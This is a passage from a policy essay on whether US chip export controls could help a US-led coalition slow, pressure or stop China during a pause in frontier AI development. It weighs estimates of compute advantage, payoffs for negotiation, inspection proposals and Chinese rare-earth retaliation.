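Both sides can be right, but about different periods. China's current shortage of compute would help a coalition impose a pause of a year or two, but a ten-year pause would have to contend with the chip industry China is building. Rhodium Group estimates that even under strict enforcement, the American advantage in 2030 could be anywhere from five to 17 times, depending almost entirely on how fast Chinese production grows.

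### Slowing a holdout

A coalition might want to slow a holdout, get it to negotiate or stop it altogether. These aims need different policies, though people often treat them as one. Controls meant to slow a holdout must stay in place, controls meant to get it to negotiate must be removable, and controls meant to stop it must have almost no gaps.

Amodei mainly wants to slow China. In his November essay he says the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to Rhodium Group, the reasoning is that the United States can risk pacing its own development only if China slows down too.

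In Gan's model, doubling the American advantage from six times to twelve would slow China's own research by about 30 per cent. A follower six months behind a leader that halts would then take about nine months to catch up, instead of about seven and a half. Restrictions that also slowed the growth of China's compute would add more time. Still, a month or two is a small gain from a policy that needs five governments, and it comes on top of a lead that already lasts for months.

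AI Frontiers suggests a gentler version, in which the United States would sell China chips about as good as those China can make itself and limit sales to keep a fixed advantage. That would give China less reason to retaliate, but the United States would have to raise the limit whenever Huawei improved, so the holdout would keep speeding up.

### Bringing it to the table

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the premise that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. The threat would make refusing worse for China, but the deal would still have to offer China something better than permanent inferiority.

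The payoffs used earlier for China show why both parts matter. Being held in second place lowered the value of a mutual pause to 2.5, while racing alone was worth 3, so China would race. If throttling lowers the value of racing alone by 1, to 2, China prefers the pause. But if the throttling continues after China agrees to pause, and lowers the value of the pause by 1 as well, the pause is worth only 1.5 and China again prefers to race.

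Amodei proposes negotiating while keeping the controls in place, but if they stay whatever China does, they give it no reason to agree. China's loss might be smaller during a pause, because it would need fewer chips if it wasn't training frontier models. In this example, the pause would be the better choice if the loss were less than 0.5. Washington could also offer something else, such as chips for permitted uses in data centres open to inspectors.

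A threat also has to be believable. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely American policy is a muddle between loose and strict controls, because officials fear Chinese retaliation and different advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Beijing might reasonably wait to see which advisers prevail.

### Stopping it altogether

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 goes furthest. In it, Scher and colleagues propose an American-Chinese coalition that would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking inputs to countries outside it, impose sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt the development of superintelligence "if needed". By including that last measure, they concede that trade restrictions alone might fail.

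A coalition might fail because a cut-off does nothing about chips already installed. If smuggled and rented chips are almost half of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents, switching off every rented one would still leave more than 1.4 million in the country, compared with the about 1.2 million Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. China's chips are spread among many companies and are being used to serve customers, but a government determined to continue could pool them. It would not run short of electricity either. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough power in 2030 to match American compute, even though Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work.

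Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition find existing chips through intelligence work, power records and whistleblowers. They would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about half a million dollars, outside monitored sites. Members could enforce this at home, but elsewhere they would have to ask governments that had refused the pause to admit inspectors.

A cut-off also weakens each year as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds a year, a holdout with a fixed stock of chips could, after two years, train a model that would have taken nine times as many chips at the start. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, but a coalition cannot supervise a holdout's researchers or its data centres. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay makes it more likely that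 hardware will spread and supply-chain bottlenecks will loosen.

China could retaliate against a coalition by restricting mineral exports. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. In October 2025 it announced that it would require licences for magnets, and products containing them, made anywhere in the world with as little as 0.1 per cent of Chinese dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths found in nearly all strong magnets. Chipmaking machines need such magnets. China also produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, which is used in fibre-optic cables, and AI data centres need large quantities of these. Opening a rare-earth mine elsewhere takes about eight years on average.

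Retaliation of this kind has already had some effect. Under a truce, China delayed its October rules for a year and the United States suspended a rule against exports to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the looser chip controls that followed to fear of disrupted trade. But the threat has limits, since the United States announced its rule on rented chips four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and the meeting still went ahead. A complete cut-off would be a much greater provocation, and the most important plants are in Taiwan, which China claims.

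Most of these obstacles shrink if China joins the coalition. Its minerals would then add to the pressure on others, and no remaining country has millions of AI chips or a chipmaker like SMIC. A coalition led by the United States and China could perhaps keep a third country years away from the frontier, but it could not force either of them to join.

### Can rivals make a deal under threat?

People who want a pause disagree about whether the chip export controls help. Some argue that a deal takes trust as well as leverage, and that the controls have damaged trust to gain leverage that no American government meant to use for a pause. Washington imposed them to win the AI race, and Chinese state media already interpret calls to pace AI development as containment. On this view, each new restriction makes it harder for Beijing to believe that an American offer to stop is sincere.

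In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argued that pacing AI development requires mutual self-interest but not trust. Arms control between the superpowers rarely began with trust, and a state can keep to a deal with a government it considers hostile if inspectors can catch cheating.

The truce over rare earths supports that reply. Each government suspended a restriction because the other did, and in September they extended the truce by two months past its 10 November expiry date, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). Neither had to trust the other much, because either could have retaliated at once and companies notice within weeks when their licences stop arriving, whereas a secret training run is far harder to notice.

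Inspection can't fully replace trust, because a government that gives in to a threat also needs to believe that the threat will end. In about four years, American policy has gone from restricting chip sales to China to allowing them in return for payment, and back towards restricting them. China would therefore have more reason to believe a promise to lift controls if Washington lifted them in stages, each in return for something China had already done.
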